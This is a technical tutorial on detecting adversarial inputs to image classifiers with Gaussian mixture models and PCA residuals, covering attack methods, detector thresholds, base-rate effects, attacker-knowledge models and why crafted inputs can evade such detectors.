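# Detecting adversarial inputs with Gaussian mixture models and PCA residuals, and why crafted inputs escape

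## Adversarial inputs and the argument for treating them as anomalies

An adversarial input is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier labels it wrongly. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for the eye to notice, and a program that had recognised the animal in the picture now names a different one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave such inputs their usual name, "adversarial examples", and produced them for every network and every image they tried. The problem is still current. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is about pairs of images that look identical to a person but get different labels from a network.

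Many defences try to make the classifier harder to fool. Others leave the classifier unchanged and filter its inputs. The defender fits a statistical model to normal data, scores each incoming input by how unusual it is, and rejects those that score too high. Two old and fairly simple models can supply the score. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) describes normal data as a mix of overlapping bell-shaped distributions, and an input counts as unusual when it falls where their combined density is low. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which normal data vary most, and an input counts as unusual when much of it lies outside the space they span.

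### Small changes, wrong labels

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one of $k$ labels. For an image classifier, $x$ is a list of pixel values. Most experiments on adversarial inputs use one of two small collections of images, MNIST or CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, is harder to work with and takes more computation.

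The attacker starts from a normal input $x$ with true label $y$ and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to produce $x' = x + \delta$. A norm measures the size of $\delta$. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. These norms can rank the same perturbations differently. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L-infinity norm of 0.1, while turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 for both.

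With a budget $\epsilon$ for the size of the perturbation, $x'$ is an adversarial input if

$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne y.$$

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker. The definition of an adversarial input assumes that a change within the budget leaves the true label unchanged. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits match real threats poorly. A malware writer, for instance, cares only that the altered program still works. Carlini and colleagues defend the limits as a useful minimum, since a system that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

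Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard example of an adversarial input in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two images look the same to a person.

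Their explanation of how small changes to pixels can have a large effect starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are 784 pixels and every weight has magnitude $m$. If the attacker moves each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by $78.4m$. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total typically changes by about $2.8m$. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

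An MNIST comparison by Szegedy and colleagues fits this account. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations computed for a particular network reduced its accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06. A detector that only looked for large noise would flag the images with random noise and miss the adversarial ones.

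To find a harmful direction, the attacker uses the gradient, which tells how the network's error changes as each pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step,

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the error that training had pushed down. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the budget. The attack that researchers call C&W, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, fixes no budget and searches for the smallest perturbation that works. It minimises $\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(x')$, where $\ell$ falls as the target label pulls ahead of its nearest rival and $c$ sets the balance between the two aims. A further setting, $\kappa$, controls how far ahead the target label has to be. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack yields "low-confidence" inputs that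 only just cross into the wrong class, and a larger $\kappa$ yields "high-confidence" ones at the price of a larger perturbation.

### Hidden layers and features

A neural network works in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and, in the most common design, replaces negative values with zero. The last layer outputs one number per label, called a logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. The layers between the pixels and the logits are called hidden layers, and the values they compute are called features. Two photographs of dogs may differ at nearly every pixel and still have similar features in a late hidden layer, because training leads the network to keep information relevant to the label and discard the rest.

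That makes it tempting to fit a statistical model to features, and many detectors do this instead of using pixels. The survey *Anomalous Example Detection in Deep Learning* (2020) describes one detector that fits a separate Gaussian mixture to the hidden values of each class. If the network wrongly labels an image of a cat "dog", the image's hidden values should differ from those of real dogs, though how much depends on the layer. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) describes a trade-off: early layers are hard to model with a mixture because they hold so many values in such irregular arrangements, while late layers are easier to model, but the altered cat may already lie close to the real dogs there.

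### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Researchers turned to detecting and rejecting adversarial inputs partly because most attempts to make networks label them correctly had failed (Carlini and Wagner, 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*). *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) argues that a correct label is often worthless anyway. If an attacker submits his own image and only he sees the result, a correct label helps no honest user, but detecting the attack lets the operator block him. If he has altered someone else's image on its way to the classifier, a correct label may have some value, but Miller and colleagues would still want to detect the attack first. For example, a hospital that learns a scan was doctored should take a new one.

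A detector consists of a score $s(x)$, which is higher for more unusual inputs, and a threshold $\tau$. It rejects $x$ when $s(x) > \tau$. The inputs it accepts form its acceptance region. The defender sets the threshold using normal data held out from fitting. With 10,000 held-out images, a threshold between the 100th and 101st highest scores rejects exactly 100 of them, or 1%.

That 1% is the false positive rate, the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly rejects. The defender can choose this rate in advance, as long as later normal inputs resemble the held-out ones. The true positive rate, the share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects, depends on the attack, and the defender can't measure it from normal data.

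Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve plots one against the other over all thresholds, and many papers report only the area under it, the AUROC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. A useless score gives 50% and a perfect one 100%. A high AUROC can hide poor detection at low false positive rates. If every adversarial input scores higher than exactly 90% of normal inputs, the AUROC is 90%, but a threshold that rejects only 1% of normal inputs catches no attacks. Carlini and Wagner ask for the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. They warn that accuracy is no better a guide than AUROC, because a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it raises no false alarms and worthless if it rejects most normal images.

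Even 1% may be far too many. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is adversarial, and that the detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector rejects 95. They also contain 999,900 normal inputs, of which it rejects 9,999. So 95 alarms out of 10,094 are real, fewer than one in 100. In the form of Bayes' theorem:

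$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0094.$$

Even if the detector caught every attack, only 100 of its 10,099 alarms would be real, which is still under 1%. The false positive rate matters more, and it would have to drop to about one in 10,500 before half the alarms were real.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. He also cited studies of power station and paper mill operators, which suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm by the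 time half of its warnings are false.

The harm from false positives depends on what happens after the system rejects an input. If a phone fails to recognize its owner's face one time in 100, the owner can simply try again. Miller and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should pull over and stop when it detects an attack. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, a 1% false positive rate would trigger a false alarm about every three seconds.

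### What the attacker knows

A true positive rate means little unless we know what the attacker was trying to do. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of attacker, following a scheme by Battista Biggio and colleagues.

| Attacker | Knows that there is a detector, and its type | Knows the detector's parameters | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | no | no | oblivious |
| Limited-knowledge | yes | no | adaptive |
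| Perfect-knowledge | yes | yes | adaptive |

The name "zero-knowledge" is slightly misleading because, as Miller and colleagues point out, this attacker knows the classifier completely and only doesn't know that a detector is present. An oblivious attack like this targets only the classifier, while an adaptive attack targets the classifier and the detector together. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds the condition that the attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defender has fixed every detail of the defence. If the defender then changes something, the attacker can adapt the attack again.

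The limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but cannot inspect the trained detector itself. The attacker trains a substitute the same way on similar data, builds inputs that get past it, and tries them on the real one. Adversarial inputs built against one model often work against another. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed this between classifiers that shared no training images.

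Carlini and Wagner test the three attacks in a fixed order. They start with the oblivious attack, and if it evades the detector, they don't need to test the better-informed ones. Otherwise they try the perfect-knowledge attack, and if that fails, the limited-knowledge attack will fail too. The limited-knowledge attack is worth testing only when the detector stops the oblivious attack but not the perfect-knowledge one, because then keeping the parameters secret might protect the detector.

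Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying the oblivious attacker in an evaluation. They argue that a defence that stops this attacker has met only a bare minimum, and that the result "in no way suggests" it will stop any other. They add that Carlini and Wagner included the oblivious attacker in the 2017 paper only to show how weak some detectors were, and regret not making this plain, because others cited the paper to support testing against no other attacker.

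Their objection is an old one in cryptography. Kerckhoffs' principle is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. The parameters of a fitted mixture or PCA model look like poor secrets, because refitting on the same data gives nearly the same model and anyone with similar data can fit a close copy.

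Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They also found that many of the newer tests were too weak, often because they reused attacks built for other defences.

### The argument

The case for a detector fitted to normal data comes down to three premises.

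- Premise 1: the fitted score separates normal inputs from abnormal ones.
- Premise 2: adversarial inputs are abnormal.
- Premise 3: adversarial inputs stay abnormal when the attacker knows about the detector.

If all three hold, a threshold on the score catches adversarial inputs, whoever made them and however much they knew.

The word "abnormal" must keep one meaning throughout the argument. In Premise 1, it means that the numbers in an image or its features have a low likelihood under the mixture or a large remainder after PCA. An adversarial image is certainly abnormal in its history, because someone computed it to cause an error instead of taking it with a camera, but the score depends only on those numbers. Evidence that adversarial inputs are odd in some other way therefore does not help the detector.

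Early work suggested that Premise 2 was true. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial inputs as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compared classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural data but fail at points of low probability. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) went further and reported that adversarial inputs come from a different distribution than the original data, and that a statistical test could distinguish the two using sets of 10 to 100 inputs.

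None of this is quite what a detector needs. Random sampling can miss a pocket because it is small, even if normal data is as dense inside it as in the surrounding region. Two distributions can also differ clearly when compared using sets of 100 inputs, yet overlap so much that a single input could have come from either, and a detector has to judge inputs one at a time.

Premise 3 makes a much stronger claim than Premise 2, though the two sound alike. Premise 2 concerns the inputs that existing attacks happen to produce. Premise 3 concerns every input the attacker could have chosen. It says that for nearly every normal input $x$ with label $y$, no $x'$ meets all of these conditions at once:

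$$\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne y, \qquad s(x') \le \tau.$$

An attacker who can regularly find adversarial inputs that the detector accepts has refuted the claim that it catches them. The defender has no equally direct way to confirm the claim, because a failed search may only mean that the search was poor. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal for this reason, and they want anyone who proposes a defence to try as hard as they can to break it themselves.

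Anomaly detection remains appealing mostly because it requires neither adversarial examples nor changes to the classifier. A defender can fit a mixture or a PCA model using only normal data, which is usually plentiful. The alternative is to collect adversarial inputs and train a second classifier to tell them from normal ones, but Wang and colleagues object that such a classifier learns the attacks in its training set and may miss attacks invented later. Axelsson describes the same division in network security. Signature detection looks for known attacks and needs constant updating, while anomaly detection treats everything unusual as suspect and so could catch a new attack. The hope, which Miller and colleagues state as a hypothesis, is that machines can detect perturbations that people cannot perceive. But fitting only optimizes the model to describe normal data well, and does not train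 it to give higher anomaly scores to the particular small changes that mislead a classifier.

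## How a Gaussian mixture scores an input

In one dimension, a Gaussian density is a bell curve with a mean, where it peaks, and a variance, which sets how wide it is. In $d$ dimensions the mean $\mu$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and a $d \times d$ matrix $\Sigma$, the covariance, takes the place of the variance. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The density at a point $x$ is

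$$\mathcal N(x;\mu,\Sigma) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}|\Sigma|^{1/2}}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\Big),$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of the covariance. In two dimensions, the points of equal density form ellipses around the mean.

A single set of ellipses describes many data sets badly. Murphy (2006), in *Mixture models*, plots the heights and weights of a group of men and women, which form two overlapping clusters. A mixture gives each cluster its own Gaussian and adds them up:

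$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k), \qquad \pi_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k \pi_k = 1.$$

Each Gaussian in the sum is a component, and its weight $\pi_k$ is the share of the data it accounts for. With enough components, a mixture can approximate any density, though the components need not correspond to recognisable groups such as men and women.

### Fitting the mixture

We fit a mixture by choosing the weights, means and covariances that maximise the log-likelihood of the training data, $\sum_n \log p(x_n)$. For a single Gaussian, the best mean and covariance are those of the data. A mixture has no such formula because the sum over components is inside the logarithm (Bishop, 2006).

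The expectation-maximisation algorithm (EM) fits the mixture by starting from a guess and alternating between two calculations, because each depends on the result of the other. One uses the current components to work out which of them probably produced each point, and the other uses those results to refit the Gaussian for each component.

1. Choose the number of components $K$ and starting values for the parameters. The default in scikit-learn's *Gaussian mixture models*, the guide to a widely used software library, is to start from k-means, a simpler method that assigns every point wholly to its nearest centre.
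2. In the E-step, compute for every point $x_n$ and every component $k$ the probability that the component produced the point, called its responsibility:
$$r_{nk} = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x_n;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(x_n;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}.$$
3. In the M-step, refit each component to all the points, counting each point in proportion to its responsibility. With $N_k = \sum_n r_{nk}$,
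$$\pi_k = \frac{N_k}{N},\qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_n r_{nk}\,x_n,\qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_n r_{nk}(x_n-\mu_k)(x_n-\mu_k)^\top.$$
4. Recompute the log-likelihood. If it has risen noticeably, go back to step 2, and otherwise stop.

*The EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures*, a set of UC Irvine course notes, puts the mean updates first because the new covariances depend on the new means. A point's responsibilities determine how much it counts towards each component in these updates. For example, suppose two equally weighted components in the plane are centred at (0,0) and (6,0), each with a variance of 1 in every direction. The point (2.5,0) is a little nearer to the first centre, and its responsibilities are 0.95 and 0.05. In the M-step, it therefore counts as 95% of a point for the first component and 5% for the second.

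No iteration of EM lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, which is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, proved that this can happen even with unlimited data and three or more round, well-separated, equally weighted clusters. The log-likelihood of the bad solution can be arbitrarily far below that of the best one. From a random start, the probability of ending at a bad solution approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of components grows. Users therefore run EM from several starting points and keep the best result, or start from k-means. If a bad fit stretches one component over two clusters, the density is high in the empty space between them, and the detector accepts inputs there.

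### From log-likelihood to rejection

The score of an input is its negative log-density, $s(x) = -\log p(x)$, so unlikely inputs score high. The score depends on the units of the data, so the defender sets the threshold from the scores of held-out normal inputs.

With two components centred at (0,0) and (6,0), the log-density at either centre is about −2.5, and nearly all the density there comes from the component centred at that point. At the midpoint (3,0), both components contribute equally and the log-density is −6.3. At (3,3), which is also equidistant from the two centres but off the line between them, it is −10.8.

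In the plane, a share $e^{-r^2/2}$ of the points from a round Gaussian with variance 1 lie farther than $r$ from the centre. The share is 1% at $r = 3.03$, where the log-density is about −7.1. A detector that uses −7.1 as its threshold and rejects everything below it therefore rejects about 1% of normal points. It rejects (3,3) but accepts the midpoint.

A classifier that assigns each point to the nearer centre changes its label at the midpoint. An attacker who starts at (2.5,0) can move to (3.1,0) and get the other label, with a log-density of −6.3. The detector accepts every point on the straight line between the two centres, because the log-density is lowest at the midpoint and is still above the threshold there. The defender could raise the threshold enough to reject the midpoint, but this would also reject about 2% of normal points. It would block only a thin strip around the midpoint,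 and the attacker could still get the other label by moving to (3.5,0), beyond the strip.

The outcome depends on the distance between the classes relative to their spread. With the same 1% false positive rate, the detector would reject the midpoint if the centres were more than about 6.5 apart. If they were 20 apart, the attacker would have to move a point about 17 units from the first centre to reach the part of the acceptance region around the second. Fitting the mixture does not create such a gap. The classifier's boundary lies where the two components are equally likely, and both can be fairly likely there.

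### One density for all data, or one for each class

The score so far does not depend on the classifier's label. Suppose a network assigns the point (0,0), the centre of the first class, to the second class. The mixture of both classes gives (0,0) a log-density of −2.5, about its maximum, so the detector accepts the point.

The alternative is to fit a separate density $p(x \mid c)$ to the training data of each class. In the procedure that Miller and colleagues describe, the detector finds the predicted class, computes the input's features, evaluates them under that class's density alone, and rejects the input if the value is too low. In the example, (0,0) has a log-density of −19.8 under the second class, far below that class's 1% threshold of −6.4. The attacker's point at (3.1,0) still passes, because it is 2.9 from the second centre and the threshold allows 3.03.

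With one density for each class, the defender can also set one threshold for each class. *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties* (Zheng and Hong) does this in its detector, I-defender. A single threshold that rejects 1% of normal inputs overall can reject far more than 1% of a class whose images vary widely. Separate thresholds correct this, but each is estimated from less data. If 10,000 held-out images fall evenly into ten classes, each class has 1,000, and only the ten with the lowest likelihood determine its 1% threshold. The defender should also avoid setting thresholds on the training data, because a fitted density usually gives those points a higher likelihood than new ones, and the thresholds would then reject more normal inputs than intended.

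### Mahalanobis distance and kernel density

Many published detectors use neither EM nor the word "mixture", but their scores are special cases of the one above or close to it. The most common uses a single Gaussian for each class. The logarithm of its density is

$$\log \mathcal N(x;\mu_c,\Sigma_c) = -\tfrac12\Big(d\log 2\pi + \log|\Sigma_c| + D_c(x)^2\Big),\qquad D_c(x)^2 = (x-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(x-\mu_c),$$

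and $D_c(x)$ is the Mahalanobis distance from $x$ to the mean of class $c$. It measures distance in standard deviations instead of ordinary units. If a class has a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, with no correlation, then a point 2 units to the right of the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, and a point 2 units above it has a distance of 4.

If all classes share one covariance, the first two terms are the same for every class, so the distance alone ranks inputs exactly as the log-density does. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* that a defender who lets the covariances differ must use the full log-density. That is right when all classes share one threshold, but when each class has its own, the Mahalanobis distance is enough, because $\log|\Sigma_c|$ shifts the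 scores and the threshold of a class by the same amount.

Some detectors ignore the predicted label and use the distance to the nearest class. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) applies this to programs that tell real images from fakes, scoring each image by the smaller of its distances to the "real" and "fake" classes. Such a score nearly equals that of a mixture with one component per class. With $K$ equally weighted components and a shared covariance, the mixture's log-density exceeds the nearest component's contribution by at most $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes. Under either score, an input deep inside the wrong class therefore looks entirely normal.

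A single Gaussian fails when a class has an awkward shape. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with points scattered along the rim of an ellipse. The best single Gaussian peaks in the middle, where there are no data, while a mixture of ten components follows the rim.

At the other extreme, kernel density estimation places a small Gaussian on every one of the $N$ training points:

$$p(x) = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \mathcal N(x;\,x_n,\,h^2 I).$$

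A Gaussian kernel density estimate is a mixture with $N$ components, one centered on each training point, with equal weights and the same round covariance $h^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The only parameter to choose is the bandwidth $h$, so EM isn't needed. If $h is tiny, the density is a set of spikes and every new input looks abnormal, but if $h$ is large, the gaps between classes fill in. Murphy recommends using cross-validation to choose the $h$ that gives the highest likelihood to data left out of the fit. The likelihood of the training points can't be used to choose $h$ because it grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. The method also has to store all the training points and can be slow because it compares each new input with them.

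### Pixels or features

A defender can fit any of these densities to pixels, but the fit is likely to be poor. Photographs of the same kind of object can differ at nearly every pixel, and a cloud of such images has a complicated shape that a few ellipsoids describe badly. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*, cite noise and large variation as their reasons for not modelling images directly, and say that features usually have fewer dimensions and carry more information about what the picture shows.

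Zheng and Hong add that, because small changes to many pixels add up inside the network, the hidden values may change a lot even when the image barely changes. A large shift in the hidden values is easier to measure, but the attacker has chosen its direction to produce another class's label, so it may move the input out of one cluster and into another.

Features may not follow Gaussian distributions. *GHOST* (2025), a method for rejecting kinds of objects that a network never saw in training, fits one Gaussian to each class and justifies this with a theorem about very large networks. However, the theorem is about the network's parameters, and the paper presents its extension to features as a hypothesis. Many networks also replace negative feature values with zero, and the resulting features cannot be exactly Gaussian because a Gaussian always gives some probability to negative values. Miller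 and colleagues therefore take the logarithm of such features before fitting the mixture, and report that this improves detection.

Wan and colleagues train the classifier itself so that its features form a mixture with one round Gaussian per class. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because a feature vector can be closest to the right centre and still be far from all of them, so they add a term to the training objective that penalises distance from the centres. Their method requires retraining the classifier, which anomaly detection otherwise avoids.

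### Too many parameters, too little data

A covariance matrix in $d$ dimensions has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, which comes to 307,720 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 4.7 million for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. A mixture has one such matrix for each component, so a defender who fits a separate mixture to each class has to estimate one for every component of every class.

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class. If ten components share one class, each has about 500 images from which to estimate its covariance matrix. Five hundred points span at most 499 directions around their mean, so the estimated variance is zero in the remaining 2,573. The matrix then has no inverse, which the density formula requires. With somewhat more data, the estimated variances in those directions are positive but far too small, and the matrix is "ill-conditioned". The density formula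 divides by the variances, so small errors in them become large errors in the score. If the estimated standard deviation in some direction is 0.01, a difference of 0.1 from the mean in that direction adds 100 to an input's squared Mahalanobis distance. If the true standard deviation is 0.1, that difference is ordinary, but the detector may still reject the input.

EM can also drive the covariances towards such matrices, which Murphy calls a fundamental flaw in maximising the likelihood of a mixture. If one component is centred on a single training point and shrinks, its density at that point grows without limit. As long as the other components cover the rest of the data, the likelihood also grows without limit, even though the resulting model is worthless. The usual precaution is to keep the variances from getting too small, for instance by adding a small constant to the diagonal of every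 covariance matrix.

Other remedies restrict the covariance matrices. A diagonal covariance has only $d$ entries to estimate but ignores correlations between features. *GHOST* uses one for each class, while Miller and colleagues use diagonal matrices for a network's larger layers and full ones for the layer just before the output. A shared, or "tied", covariance is estimated from the data of all classes. *MM++* (2026), a detector of unfamiliar inputs that combines several layers, uses a tied covariance but reports that it can still be ill-conditioned when the features far outnumber the examples in a class. It therefore applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity so that every direction has some variance.

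The defender must also choose the number of components. The likelihood of the training data cannot settle this, since more components can always fit the data at least as well. A common substitute is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which in Murphy's form is

$$\mathrm{BIC} = \log p(\text{data}) - \frac{m}{2}\log N,$$

where $m$ is the number of free parameters, and the defender picks the model with the highest value. In high dimensions the penalty is enormous. For 6,000 images of a single digit, one more component with a full covariance over 784 pixels adds 308,505 parameters. It pays for itself only if it raises the log-likelihood by about 1.3 million, or 224 per image. As scikit-learn's guide notes, BIC finds the true number of components only with a great deal of data that really came from a Gaussian mixture. For features there may be no true number to find.

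Reducing the dimension first eases all these problems. Ahuja and colleagues average neighbouring values in the largest layers, then use PCA to keep only the directions that hold 99.5% of the variance. This removed up to 90% of the dimensions. Going from 784 dimensions to 78 would cut the distinct entries in each covariance matrix from 307,720 to 3,081. The smaller space keeps 99.5% of the variance of normal features. Ahuja and colleagues interpret this as 99.5% of the information in the features, but variance and information are different quantities. If a perturbation moves the features only in the discarded directions, the mixture's score does not change.

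### Does a better density detect more?

Ahuja and colleagues tested whether the more flexible models are worth their added complexity. An earlier detector by Kimin Lee and colleagues had used one Gaussian per class with a tied covariance. Lee and colleagues justified this choice by arguing that if the classes have this form, the probability of each class given the features takes the same mathematical form as a standard classifier's output. Ahuja and colleagues reply that a classifier's output can take that form even when the classes are not Gaussians with a tied covariance. They trained a small network to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart and plotted its two logits, and the two digits formed clusters of plainly different shapes. They add that even if the argument held for the last layer, it would not justify the same assumption for earlier layers.

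They then compared three density models: one with a tied covariance, one with a separate covariance for each class, and one with a mixture for each class. They fitted the mixtures with EM and chose the number of components with BIC. They fitted the densities on normal training images only and tested three layers separately. The classifiers were a small network for MNIST and two larger networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet, for CIFAR-10. The adversarial inputs came from the fast gradient sign method. The AUROC, in per cent, was as follows:

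| Classifier | Layer | Mixture per class | Separate covariances | Tied covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | last | 87.2 | 85.9 | 84.4 |
| | second to last | 88.6 | 85.7 | 66.8 |
| | third to last | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | last | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.9 |
| | second to last | 92.5 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| | third to last | 92.4 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet | last | 85.7 | 86.4 | 83.6 |
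| | second to last | 92.7 | 92.5 | 90.3 |
| | third to last | 88.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 |

(For the ResNet and the DenseNet, "layer" means the output of one of the last three blocks of layers.)

The tied covariance came last in every row. Ahuja and colleagues also tested images from unrelated collections, such as photographs of house numbers shown to the CIFAR-10 networks. Averaged over these tests and the attacks, the mixture improved on the tied covariance by 2.0 points of AUROC at the last layer, 5.5 at the next, and 8.1 at the third. They took this to confirm that a tied covariance suits only the last layer. But the gains were uneven. Two of the nine comparisons at the third layer, the MNIST attack in the table and the DenseNet's test on house numbers, account for more than three quarters of the total gain there. On one collection of photographs, the tied covariance beat the mixture by 8.6 points.

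Replacing separate covariances with a mixture barely improved the results. The largest difference in the table is 2.9 points, and in one row the mixture is slightly worse. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that the mixture's extra parameters made it harder to estimate. At the DenseNet's third layer the two models have identical figures in every test, as expected if BIC had chosen a single component for each class, though the paper does not report how many it chose.

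The experiment provides limited evidence about attacks. The fast gradient sign method isn't designed to keep the features looking normal. The CIFAR-10 perturbation had a size of 0.1. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is about 14 times as large as the one that made a classifier label the panda a gibbon. The paper also doesn't report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, the figure that Carlini and Wagner ask for.

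The final test used a classifier that recognised human activities in short video clips with 84.1% accuracy. The attack added a four-pixel-wide border to every frame without changing the picture inside, which cut accuracy to 4.2% when the attacker knew the classifier. At the last layer, the detection AUROC was 99.4% with separate covariances, 97.6% with mixtures, and 83.2% with a tied covariance. Ahuja and colleagues call this attack "white-box", but it was oblivious. They also tested the classifier's own confidence as a score, treating low confidence as suspicious. Its AUROC was 12%, worse than chance, because the attacked clips usually got more confident predictions than the normal ones. Treating high confidence as suspicious would have given an AUROC of 88% on this attack without a density model.

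## How a PCA residual scores an input

Before fitting their densities, Ahuja and colleagues used PCA to discard the directions in which features hardly vary. A PCA detector scores an input by how far it extends in those directions. Normal data barely vary there, so even a small deviation is suspicious.

### Principal components

PCA starts from the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ as a single Gaussian. The defender estimates both from normal data and then finds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the directions $u_i$ that the matrix stretches without turning:

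$$\Sigma u_i = \lambda_i u_i.$$

The eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of normal data along $u_i$. The principal components are the eigenvectors sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Normal data vary most along $u_1$, and each later component has the greatest variance of all directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. The data's coordinates along these directions are uncorrelated, as Jolliffe and Cadima explain in *Principal component analysis* (2016). *The MVPMODEL Procedure*, part of the manual for the commercial statistics program SAS, credits the method to Pearson in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933.

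An input's coordinate along $u_i$, measured from the mean, is $y_i = u_i^\top(x-\mu)$. All $d$ coordinates together give back the input exactly. PCA keeps only the first $k$ and rebuilds an approximation from them:

$$\hat x = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i u_i = \mu + U_kU_k^\top(x-\mu),$$

where the columns of $U_k$ are the first $k$ eigenvectors. Computing the $k$ coordinates is the projection, and adding up the pieces is the reconstruction. The points that can be rebuilt exactly form a flat surface through the mean, the retained subspace, and $\hat x$ is the point on it nearest to $x$.

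Suppose each input consists of three uncorrelated numbers with variances of 9, 4 and 0.01. The eigenvectors are the three axes. With $k=2$, the retained subspace is the horizontal plane of the first two axes, which accounts for 13 of the 13.01 units of variance, or 99.9%. Normal data form a flat cloud around this plane, with standard deviations of 3 and 2 within it and 0.1 vertically.

Defenders often choose the smallest $k$ that keeps a given share of the variance, but there is no standard share. *Competitive and Recreational Running Kinematics Examined Using Principal Components Analysis* gives 85% as an example, while Ahuja and colleagues kept 99.5%. The components also depend on the units. If the third number in the example is a length in metres, recording it in centimetres raises its variance from 0.01 to 100, and the third axis becomes the first component. *Seven confluence principles*,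 a study from computational chemistry, notes that PCA on the correlation matrix avoids this problem because it first gives every variable a variance of 1. Scaling may matter when PCA is applied to features rather than to pixels, which all share one scale.

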